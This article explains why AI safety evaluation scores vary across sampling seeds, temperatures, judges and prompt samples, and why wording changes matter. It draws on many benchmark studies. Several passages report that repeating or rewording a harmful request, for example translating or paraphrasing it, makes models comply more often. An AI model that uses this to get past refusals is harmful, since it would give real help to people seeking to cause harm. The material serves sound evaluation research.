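# Reliability of repeated AI safety evaluation scores across seeds and prompt samples

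## What repeating a safety evaluation can show

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something its developer wants it to avoid, such as helping with a crime. For language models, an evaluator usually sends the model a list of harmful requests, called prompts, and passes the answers to a judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or a second language model. The judge marks whether each answer complies with the request. The share of answers that the judge marks as complying is the harmful-compliance rate, the single percentage that usually goes into a report or a release decision.

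In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used this approach with SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 risk categories. Their judge was a small language model that the benchmark's developers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers.

A run is one pass through such a procedure, with every prompt answered once and every answer scored. A second run on the same model usually gives a slightly different score, mainly because a language model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely option, and a number called the sampling seed starts the random process. The model can therefore refuse a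 borderline request under one seed and answer it helpfully under another. Larsen (2025) found in *The Instability of Safety* that between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once across seeds and temperatures.

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a language model, model A, on 200 harmful requests. If the evaluator could repeat the run a very large number of times, changing only the sampling seed, the judge would mark 6% of all the answers as complying, or 12 per run on average. A single run could easily produce 11 such answers (5.5%) and the next one 14 (7%), even though model A did not change. In practice, the evaluator can't observe the 6% and has to estimate it from one run or a handful of runs.

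### The classical model of a score

Psychologists met the same problem with tests for people, and in the early twentieth century they settled on a very simple model of it, now known as classical test theory:

X = T + E

X is the observed score from one run, and T is the true score, which is the average observed score over all possible repetitions. E is the error, which is X minus T. For model A in the invented example, T is 6%, so the run that scored 5.5% had an error of −0.5 percentage points and the run that scored 7% had an error of +1 percentage point.

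The name "true score" can mislead, because T is only the average result of a procedure, including the procedure's faults. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of long-winded refusal for compliance on every run, that error is part of T, and repetition will not remove it. T also depends on what counts as a repetition. If the evaluator reuses the same 200 prompts and changes only the seed, T is an average for those prompts. Using 200 new prompts each time makes T an average over a larger pool of prompts, which may well be a different number.

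Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, raise a serious objection to using this model for AI. They point out that almost every AI evaluation reports a plain average and so assumes the classical model, mostly without acknowledging it. The model requires errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this requirement because the phrasing of a prompt, the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message) each push the score in a particular direction. They add a separate term to the equation for each shift.

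This objection probably matters little for a fixed procedure. With one wording, one temperature and one system prompt, the errors average to zero because T is defined as the average. The objection matters when someone treats the T from one wording and one temperature as the model's general tendency. Model A's 6% describes its behavior under the conditions the evaluator used. A different system prompt could move it to 3% or 10%, and repeating the original run would not reveal that.

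So far there has been only one model. The reliability coefficient, the central quantity of classical test theory, needs several. Suppose the evaluator runs the same 200 prompts on a dozen models. Their observed scores will differ, partly because some of the models really are safer than others and partly because of error. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread. Because errors and true scores are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so that var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and the reliability coefficient is the real part as a share of the whole:

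reliability = var(T) / var(X)

A coefficient of 1 would mean that all the differences among the twelve observed scores are real, and a coefficient of 0 would mean that they are all noise. The twelve models are the objects of measurement here, the things whose real differences make up var(T). Model A alone has no reliability coefficient because a single true score has no spread. The coefficient also changes with the set of objects, which is why *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a value of 0.52 as a property of the judge when the collection of answers largely determines it.

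Someone who has to decide about one model usually wants to know how far off its score might be, in percentage points. The standard error of measurement gives this:

standard error of measurement = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

SD(X) is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Reliability is the share of their variance that is real, so 1 minus reliability is the share due to error, and multiplying the square root of that share by SD(X) gives the standard error of measurement in points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives an example in which the scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is then about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval around any one score extends about 3.2 points in each direction. Two models closer together than that may swap places when someone repeats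 the evaluation, even with a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is an average over the group, and scores near 50% have more sampling noise than scores near 0% or 100%, so it can overstate the error for a model that almost never complies.

Evaluators cannot observe T, so they have to estimate reliability from observed scores. The most direct method is test–retest, in which they run all twelve models twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The true scores are the same in both runs, so if the errors are independent between runs and similar in size, the correlation estimates the reliability coefficient.

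As the Stanford AIMS Lab notes, test–retest correlation combines every source of change between the two occasions into one number, so a low correlation doesn't show whether the sampling, the judge or an unannounced update to a hosted model caused the change. It also misses any shift that affects all the models equally. If a new version of the judge adds three points to every score, the correlation stays the same, so it helps to look at the scores themselves as well.

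An evaluator with only one model cannot correlate scores across models and must use the spread among repeated runs instead. Fraser and colleagues did this by running their benchmark five times on one unchanged model. They concluded that a "lucky" or "unlucky" run could affect how a researcher interprets the result.

### Reliable, valid and consistent

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Validity is whether the evidence supports the interpretation of a score. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. The equivalent in a safety evaluation is often a judge with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. Adding a second judge won't necessarily help, because both may have the same bias and agree closely.

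Suppose the judge in the invented example marks an answer as complying whenever the model goes along with the request, even if the answer is useless. The 6% would then be repeatable but a poor guide to how often model A gives real help to a criminal. Something similar happens with real judges. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers that their judge had labelled as fulfilling requests for hate speech, and found that some were essentially harmless. They found this by examining the answers themselves, whereas more runs would only have produced the same label more often.

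The Stanford AIMS Lab describes reliability as necessary for validity. This is right for a single score, because one run supports very little if scores vary randomly between runs. But the average of many noisy runs can still be accurate, as long as the noise is random.

The third property, which engineers also call reliability, belongs to the AI system rather than to the measurement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the definition in the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which is roughly the ability of a thing to do its job without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. To measure outcome consistency, one of their twelve metrics,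 they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)² and average over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A model that complies with a certain harmful request half the time is as inconsistent as possible by this formula. An evaluator can still measure the 50% rate precisely by sending the request a few thousand times and counting how often the model complies. Another few thousand attempts would give almost the same figure.

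The same confusion can arise with a whole set of prompts. Two models could both have a long-run compliance rate of 6% on the 200 requests, even if one complies every time with the same 12 requests and never with the other 188, while the other complies with each request 6% of the time. The formula of Rabanser and colleagues, applied to compliance instead of success, gives 1 for the first model and about 0.77 for the second. According to the Princeton University comment, developers can target failures that always occur on the same identifiable tasks, but have nothing specific to fix when the failures move from run to run. Scattered failures also help an attacker, who can repeat a request until the model complies.

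Inconsistent behaviour adds to measurement error. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the model with 12 fixed failures scores exactly 6% on every run, while the other model's score varies. The evaluator can average out this variation by running the evaluation more times, but that doesn't make the model's behaviour any more consistent. It therefore seems best to use "reliability" for the measurement and "consistency" for the system.

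### Three claims behind one percentage

An evaluator who reports that "Model A has a harmful-compliance rate of 6%" might mean any of three things, each with its own noise.

The narrowest claim that repeating a safety evaluation can support is about how one checkpoint, a fixed set of trained model weights, performs on the prompts tested. *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the corresponding quantity "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the specific questions in the benchmark. Noise in this measurement comes from the sampling of answers and from any inconsistency in the judge, and repeating the evaluation reduces both kinds.

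Usually, though, people care about harmful requests in general, and the 200 on the list are only a sample of them. This second claim, about this checkpoint on prompts of this kind, corresponds to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. It has all the noise of the narrow claim, plus the variation that comes from sampling prompts. Model A would have a somewhat different long-run rate on another 200 requests written by the same people to the same brief. Running the original 200 a hundred times would give a precise rate for those requests but would not reduce the uncertainty from sampling prompts. NIST therefore shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy in its announcement, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind.

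To make this claim, the evaluator also has to define what "of this kind" covers. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, but real misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly across them.

The broadest claim is about the training recipe, meaning the data, method and settings used. Training also involves chance, so the same recipe yields a different checkpoint when the seed changes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study that retrained the early language model BERT from many seeds, warned that observations of a single model are hard to generalise to the procedure that created it.

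The warning applies to safety scores as well. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models further on ordinary, harmless data, and repeated each training run with five seeds. In their most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the models' answers, since they were scored at a temperature of 0.7. *SafeEvo* (2026) examines two of the sources of variation separately. It reports scores over four training seeds of an identical recipe, and it resamples its 159 harmful prompts to see how much the comparison between two training conditions depends on them. Four seeds are much better than one, but still few for judging how widely a recipe's results vary.

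| Claim | What stays fixed | Where chance comes in |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint on these prompts | Weights and prompts | Sampled answers, judge |
| This checkpoint on prompts of this kind | Weights | Sampled answers, judge, prompt sample |
| This recipe on prompts of this kind | Training data, method and settings | Sampled answers, judge, prompt sample, training seed |

Which claim matters depends on the decision. An engineer checking whether a rerun agrees with last week's score needs only the narrow claim. Someone deciding whether to release model A needs the claim about prompts of this kind, because users won't limit themselves to the prompts on the list. A researcher who proposes a safer training recipe needs more than one checkpoint to support a claim about the recipe, but often has only one. Fraser and colleagues observe that in work on fine-tuning and safety, researchers run most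 experiments just once, with a single setting, because of the cost of computing.

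## Rerunning the same prompts: how much scores move and why

Scores move between runs even when the checkpoint and the prompts stay the same, which should be the easiest case to repeat. The software picks the words of each answer partly at random, the hardware may round the arithmetic differently, and the judge may give the same answer two different labels.

### Random sampling and temperature

The temperature setting changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or word fragments) before the software draws one. At temperature t, the software raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that for one harmful request in the invented example, model A gives a 90% chance to a first token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a helpful answer. At a temperature of 1, it starts to comply one time in ten. At 0.5, the odds of refusal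 rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so it starts to comply about once in 80 attempts. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so model A always refuses. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely draw at the start can replace a refusal with a full set of instructions.

Larsen measured the effect in four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (trained weights). Each model answered 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five seeds each, giving 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The numbers below are the share of prompts that "flipped", meaning that the five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label. They come from the October 2026 revision of the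 paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average across the four models rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Larsen also computed a Safety Stability Index (SSI) for each prompt, which is the share of its answers that received the most common label:

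SSI = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers)

One request for copyrighted material, for example, drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. Calculated separately for each temperature, the mean SSI was 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. The drop is small because most prompts get the same label every time at any temperature. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI over all 20 answers is below 0.8, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

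Temperature also changed the average compliance rate, which was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen thinks this may reflect less coherent answers rather than safer behaviour. Two runs at different temperatures are therefore not repeats of each other, even if everything else is the same.

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests, 20% of the 30 misinformation requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. These shares imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest overall count in the paper is about 125, so the categories may overlap or rest on slightly different data. That discrepancy is too small to explain the concentration in copyright requests. Models seem inconsistent about whether reproducing a song or a book passage is harmful at all,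 and a benchmark without copyright requests would probably look much steadier.

Many of the flips also involve the middle label, partial compliance. Across all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal. The last version is closest to a harmful-compliance rate that counts only full compliance, so an evaluator who reports such a rate would see fewer than half as many prompts flip.

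### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Larsen compared the five greedy answers to each prompt and found that all five were byte-for-byte identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

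*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces differences between answers to the same prompt to batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the number in the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the software splits up its sums, which changes the rounding and so slightly shifts the model's scores for the next token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this shift can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, and the two answers differ from that point on. The Thinking Machines Lab paper argues that the common explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because the same calculation on the same inputs normally gives exactly the same result even on parallel hardware.

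*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the company's work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. A refusal is usually clear well before that point, so a late divergence will often change the wording but not the label. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives evidence of this from a refusal evaluation in which only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between greedy reruns, but the label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

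Fixing the seed does not help here because a seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines Lab proposes a remedy, software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Evaluators can install it on their own machines, though the model then runs somewhat slower, but they cannot install it for a model that a company hosts. The same numerical noise affects any comparison between two versions of a model.

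Even a perfectly repeatable greedy run would miss less likely responses, because it always picks the most likely next token. In the example above, it would record a refusal for a request that model A starts to answer one time in ten at temperature 1. Larsen recommends low temperatures for deploying models where safety is critical, which makes sense if users will get the model at that setting. If they won't, an evaluation at temperature 0 gives a more stable but less useful result.

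### What a flip rate measures

Flip rates are easy to misread, because they grow with the number of repeats. If a model complies with a request with probability q, independently on each run, the chance that k runs do not all agree is

1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

The model from the first section complies with each of the 200 requests 6% of the time. On average, 11% of the prompts would flip over two runs, 27% over five and 71% over twenty, even though the model stays the same. With enough runs, every prompt whose label can vary will flip. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, reports the same pattern for failures, which increased with the number of runs for every model it tested.

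Rates from studies with different numbers of repeats can't be compared. Larsen's 24.9% comes from 20 answers per prompt at four different temperatures, and his 7.8% from five answers at one temperature, so these differences in design could explain most of the gap. The stability index also depends on the number of repeats, though less strongly. If a model complies exactly half the time, its expected index is about 0.69 with five answers and 0.59 with twenty, so fewer repeats make the model look more stable.

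A better measure for comparing studies is the chance that two runs disagree about the same prompt, which is 2q(1 − q) when there are two labels. Its expected value does not depend on the number of runs, and evaluators can estimate it by calculating the share of answer pairs with different labels. For the 6% model, it is 11.3% for two runs or twenty. For Larsen's copyright request, where the three labels received 2, 11 and 7 answers, 113 of the 190 possible pairs disagree, or 59%. The consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues contains the same information, since (2q − 1)² equals 1 minus twice this chance.

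None of these measures shows how much the overall score moves, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Between two runs of the 6% model, about 23 of the 200 labels would change. Each change is equally likely to go either way, so the typical net change is the square root of 23, or just under 5 answers, which moves the harmful-compliance rate by about 2.4 percentage points. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the flips very nearly cancelled, but the paper's main summary measure still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight reruns per model.

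### Evidence from models of 2026

Larsen tested small, fairly old models and leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. The best recent evidence comes from AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, so repeated runs have more chances to diverge. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) had four recent models attempt 110 ordinary office tasks five times each. In each task, a careless action, such as revealing a colleague's resignation in a shared calendar, would do harm.

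Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe on all five attempts for 23.6% of the tasks and on at least one attempt for 46.4%, so about 23% of the tasks had mixed results. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 9.1% and 51.8%, so about 43% had mixed results. DeepSeek therefore ranks above Gemini if one safe attempt is enough, but below it if all five must be safe. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of the tasks, so at most 27.3% had mixed results.

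These rates are not typical of office work, because the task writers began with tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely in two out of three runs, and such borderline tasks should flip more than most. Some of the flips may also be due to judge errors. The judge, again GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of the 300 attempts they checked. Requiring all five attempts to be safe makes the result very sensitive to such errors. If a judge had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe attempt, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 23% of the tasks.

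Hosted models' scores can also change by much more than sampling noise. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 flawed engineering problems that a model should reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. If it had an independent 26-in-30 chance of rejecting each problem, the count would typically vary by about 2, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a fall to 12. Scores for two other models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5, barely changed between the same occasions. The paper doesn't establish whether the company changed the hosted model or whether Opus 5 varies more than the first three runs showed. Three repeats on one afternoon would not have exposed the problem, so it seems wise to spread repeats over several days and record the date of each.

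*GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for hardware design, reports that evaluators cannot set a fixed temperature for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its developers instead ran each Anthropic model three times and found a standard deviation between runs of 1.85 points out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. They acknowledge that three runs give only a rough estimate of this standard deviation.

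### A judge that disagrees with itself

When the judge is a language model, it has the same sources of randomness as the model under test. To separate the judge's randomness from the model's, an evaluator has to score the same answer more than once. Larsen did this with data he already had. Where all five greedy answers to a prompt were identical, any difference in their labels had to come from the judge.

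The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have given mixed labels to about 51, although prompts with identical answers may not be typical of the rest. The judge was also much more consistent on Llama's answers than on Qwen's, so a noise figure for a judge applies only to the kind of answer it was measured on.

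Larsen had left this judge at its default temperature of 1.0. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same oversight in aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source evaluation code. The code called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass-or-fail verdicts on some borderline answers disagreed up to about half the time.

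Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers under several settings, and the verdict still changed on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items even when the software could choose only the most likely token. He adds that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges cannot apply this partial fix.

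Near-ties probably explain much of this variation. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) studied judges that choose the safer of two answers and found that their votes could change between runs at temperature 0. The paper points out that a tiny numerical difference can change a vote only if the judge rated the two answers almost equally. On this view, a changing vote identifies a case that is too close to call. The paper recommends repeating and averaging such judges' verdicts.

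Rescoring changed the results much less in *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about images in which a harmful purpose may emerge gradually. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored identical outputs from five models three times, rating answers from 1 to 5 for safety or helpfulness. The standard deviation of a model's average score across the three rounds was between about 0.003 and 0.066 points, while the models' average safety scores in one of the two settings ranged from about 2.0 to 4.2.

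The two results are compatible because Tamba looked at individual verdicts near the boundary, while Liu and colleagues looked at averages over whole sets of conversations. If a judge's score for each answer varied by half a point from call to call, and those errors were independent, the average over 1,000 answers would move by only about 0.016 points. Tamba's seven items show how unsteady a verdict can be, but not how far an overall score would move, because that depends on how many answers are borderline.

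If 10 of model A's 200 answers in the invented evaluation were so close to the line that the judge's verdict was a coin toss, the number of these marked as complying would typically vary by about 1.6 between scorings, or 0.8 percentage points. That is noticeable for a score of 6%, although smaller than the noise from sampling new answers for the model with scattered failures. It could matter a great deal if a release depends on the score staying below a fixed limit. Rescoring could also swap the order of closely ranked models, such as two that had average safety scores of 2.50 and 2.49 in one setting of MTMCS-Bench.

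A judge's temperature can also affect individual scores much more than it affects their average. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for a single answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the judge's ranking of the answers hardly changed. This was an easy test, because the ranking used the mean of five scores and the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A single score at temperature 1.0 would be a much weaker guide to small differences between answers.

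Some evaluations don't need a model as judge. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents using programs that check what happened, for instance whether a dummy password reached an outside server. Such a check can still be wrong, but it should give the same verdict each time on the same record, so variation between runs comes from the agent and its environment. This works for actions that leave a trace, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a written answer would help a criminal.

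### Replacing the judge

Scoring the same answers with a different judge usually changes the result more than rerunning the first judge. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of his models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 texts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. By comparison, Claude, the first judge, labelled identical answers differently in 0.44% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

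The two judges also disagreed mostly in one direction. The Claude judge marked 940 answers as full compliance that the Llama judge had marked as refusals, while the reverse happened only 6 times. The share of answers marked as full compliance was therefore 5.6% with the Llama judge and 8.3% with the Claude judge. More repeats with either judge would not close that gap, because each judge defines a different true score in the classical model.

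Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put these effects into one equation. They had five models answer the same scenarios several times, and used the same five models as judges of every answer. Each score is the sum of the tested model's average, an effect of the scenario, an effect of the particular answer, a constant offset for the judge, and a residual. For n scenarios, m answers to each and K judges from a panel of K_tot, the variance of the average score is

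σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The judge term contains neither n nor m, so adding scenarios or answers does not change it. It shrinks only when the evaluator adds judges, and it reaches zero when the whole panel scores everything.

One of their two benchmarks, MindEval, has 50 simulated mental-health conversations, which the judges scored from 1 to 5 on qualities including safety. Taking square roots of the estimated terms gives the typical error in points for an evaluation with one conversation per scenario and one judge picked at random from the panel:

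| Source of error | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sampling of answers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Residual, including judge noise | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Choice of judge | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The residual includes any noise from rerunning the same judge, as well as cases where a judge is unusually strict about a particular scenario. Zhu and colleagues could not separate the two because they scored each answer only once per judge, but the rerun noise is probably smaller than the residual. The choice of judge matters several times more than even the whole residual. Their panel somewhat exaggerates the effect of that choice for an evaluator who would never pick Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge. On MT-Bench, their other benchmark, this small model rated itself level with the best model, although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

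Some judges are stricter than others, and how much stricter depends on which model they are scoring. The choice of judge can therefore change a ranking, which would not happen if the difference were the same for every model. On MT-Bench, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in roughly half of the simulated evaluations, and this stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues raised the number of scores per question from 5 to 50. A judge's strictness also varies between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's strictness on one benchmark and use it to correct scores on others.

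*CyclicJudge* proposes rotating the judges. The evaluator shuffles the scenarios and assigns the five judges in turn, so that each scores a fifth of the answers instead of all of them. The judges' average offsets then cancel, and the evaluation costs about as much as using one judge if their prices are similar. With five scores per MT-Bench question, rotation reduced the share of simulated evaluations that disagreed with the full panel about the best model from 51% to 20%. With 50 scores per question, rotation brought it down to 0.2%. The panel's average is only a reference point, however, because rotation preserves any mistake that all five judges share.

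Rotation also can't make new scores comparable with earlier ones when an evaluator has to change judges, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the old one. The safest course is to keep the answers from earlier runs and score them again with the new judge. If model A's old answers go from 6% to 8%, the change of judge caused the increase, and the evaluator should compare any new run with the 8%.

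## Changing the prompts: sampling, wording and answer format

Model A's score on 200 prompts can change if the evaluator draws a different 200, rewords the same requests, or converts them to multiple choice. Repeating the run on the original prompts, however many times, doesn't show how the model would have scored after any of these changes.

### Fixed prompts and sampled prompts

The choice of prompts is a source of error when a claim extends beyond the prompts tested. A developer might keep a list of 50 requests that an earlier version of a model wrongly answered, and check that the new version refuses them all. If the claim is only about those 50 requests, the prompts are fixed and choosing them adds no error. If the claim also covers requests that aren't on the list, the 50 are a sample.

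Rerunning the same prompts can miss much of the variation that comes from drawing new ones. Both invented models have a long-run compliance rate of 6%. The first fails on the same 12 prompts every time, so its score is identical on every run of those prompts. The second model's failures are scattered, and its score typically varies by about 1.7 percentage points. Now suppose the evaluator draws 200 new requests for each run from a large pool, and the first model always complies with 6% of the pool and never with the rest. Its score now also varies by about 1.7 points, because some draws include more of those requests than others. The second model's score varies no more than before, because its chance of complying is the same for every request. Repeating the same prompts would therefore give the right noise figure for the second model but make the first model's score look exact when it isn't.

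The distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy comes from the full guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested ways of analysing both with 22 models and three benchmarks of ability. The usual error bar is calculated from the spread of scores across questions, which treats the questions as a sample. NIST therefore considers it valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for a claim about the benchmark's own questions.

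The guide also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. For one AI model and a list of harmful requests, the simplest version is

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model complies with prompt i, μ sets the level for a typical prompt, and uᵢ is how far prompt i departs from that level. The method assumes that these departures follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and estimates σ from the data. If the model has a 2% chance of complying with a typical prompt and σ is 1.5, the chance is about 8% for a prompt one standard deviation above the typical one and about 0.5% for a prompt one standard deviation below it.

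The fitted statistical model separates variation between prompts from inconsistency on the same prompt. NIST illustrates this with two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. When asked about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. When asked about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions.

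Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods when the models' assumptions held. Those assumptions are harder to check in a safety evaluation where failures are rare. Model A complies about 12 times in 200, which is too few to show much about the shape of the curve, and a single run can't separate the two kinds of variation without relying heavily on an assumption about that shape. Mixed models also help with repeated answers to the same prompt, which are not independent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used them this way on two safety benchmarks, giving each prompt its own level.

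People usually write or collect benchmark prompts rather than sampling them at random from a defined population, so the interval covers, at best, other prompts that the same people might have written. It doesn't account for how those prompts differ from what users actually send. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, a draft of a separate NIST guide, AI 800-2, advises organisations not to generalise benchmark results beyond their intended scope.

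### Rewording the same request

Research on prompt wording began with tests of ability. Sclar and colleagues found that scores could vary widely between prompt formats with the same meaning, and in 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues argued for testing models with many versions of each prompt. Newer work applies this idea to safety evaluations.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models, all fairly old by now, answered every version at temperature 0, and a Claude model judged whether each answer gave useful help. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with. The middle column is the average rate across the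 five wordings.

| Model | Original wording | Average of five wordings | At least one of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

The last column supports the paper's title, since between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other. But the original wording gave a higher unsafe rate than the average wording for three of the five models, so it did not generally make them look safer than they are on a typical phrasing. The last column applies to a persistent user who tries all five versions, and the middle column to a user who tries one at random. A sixth wording could raise the rates in the last column but not lower them, just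 as flip rates grow with the number of repeats.

Some of these differences could have been ordinary repeat noise. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their text, none of the 370 labels changed for either model. The wording therefore almost certainly caused these two models' extra failures. Zhou and colleagues did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

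No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and all but one of those six showed less compliance. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The same procedure also made models refuse 6% to 18% of a set of harmless prompts that they had answered in the original wording. Rewording seems to shift decisions in both directions, so a safety score can stay almost the same while the model answers different requests unsafely.

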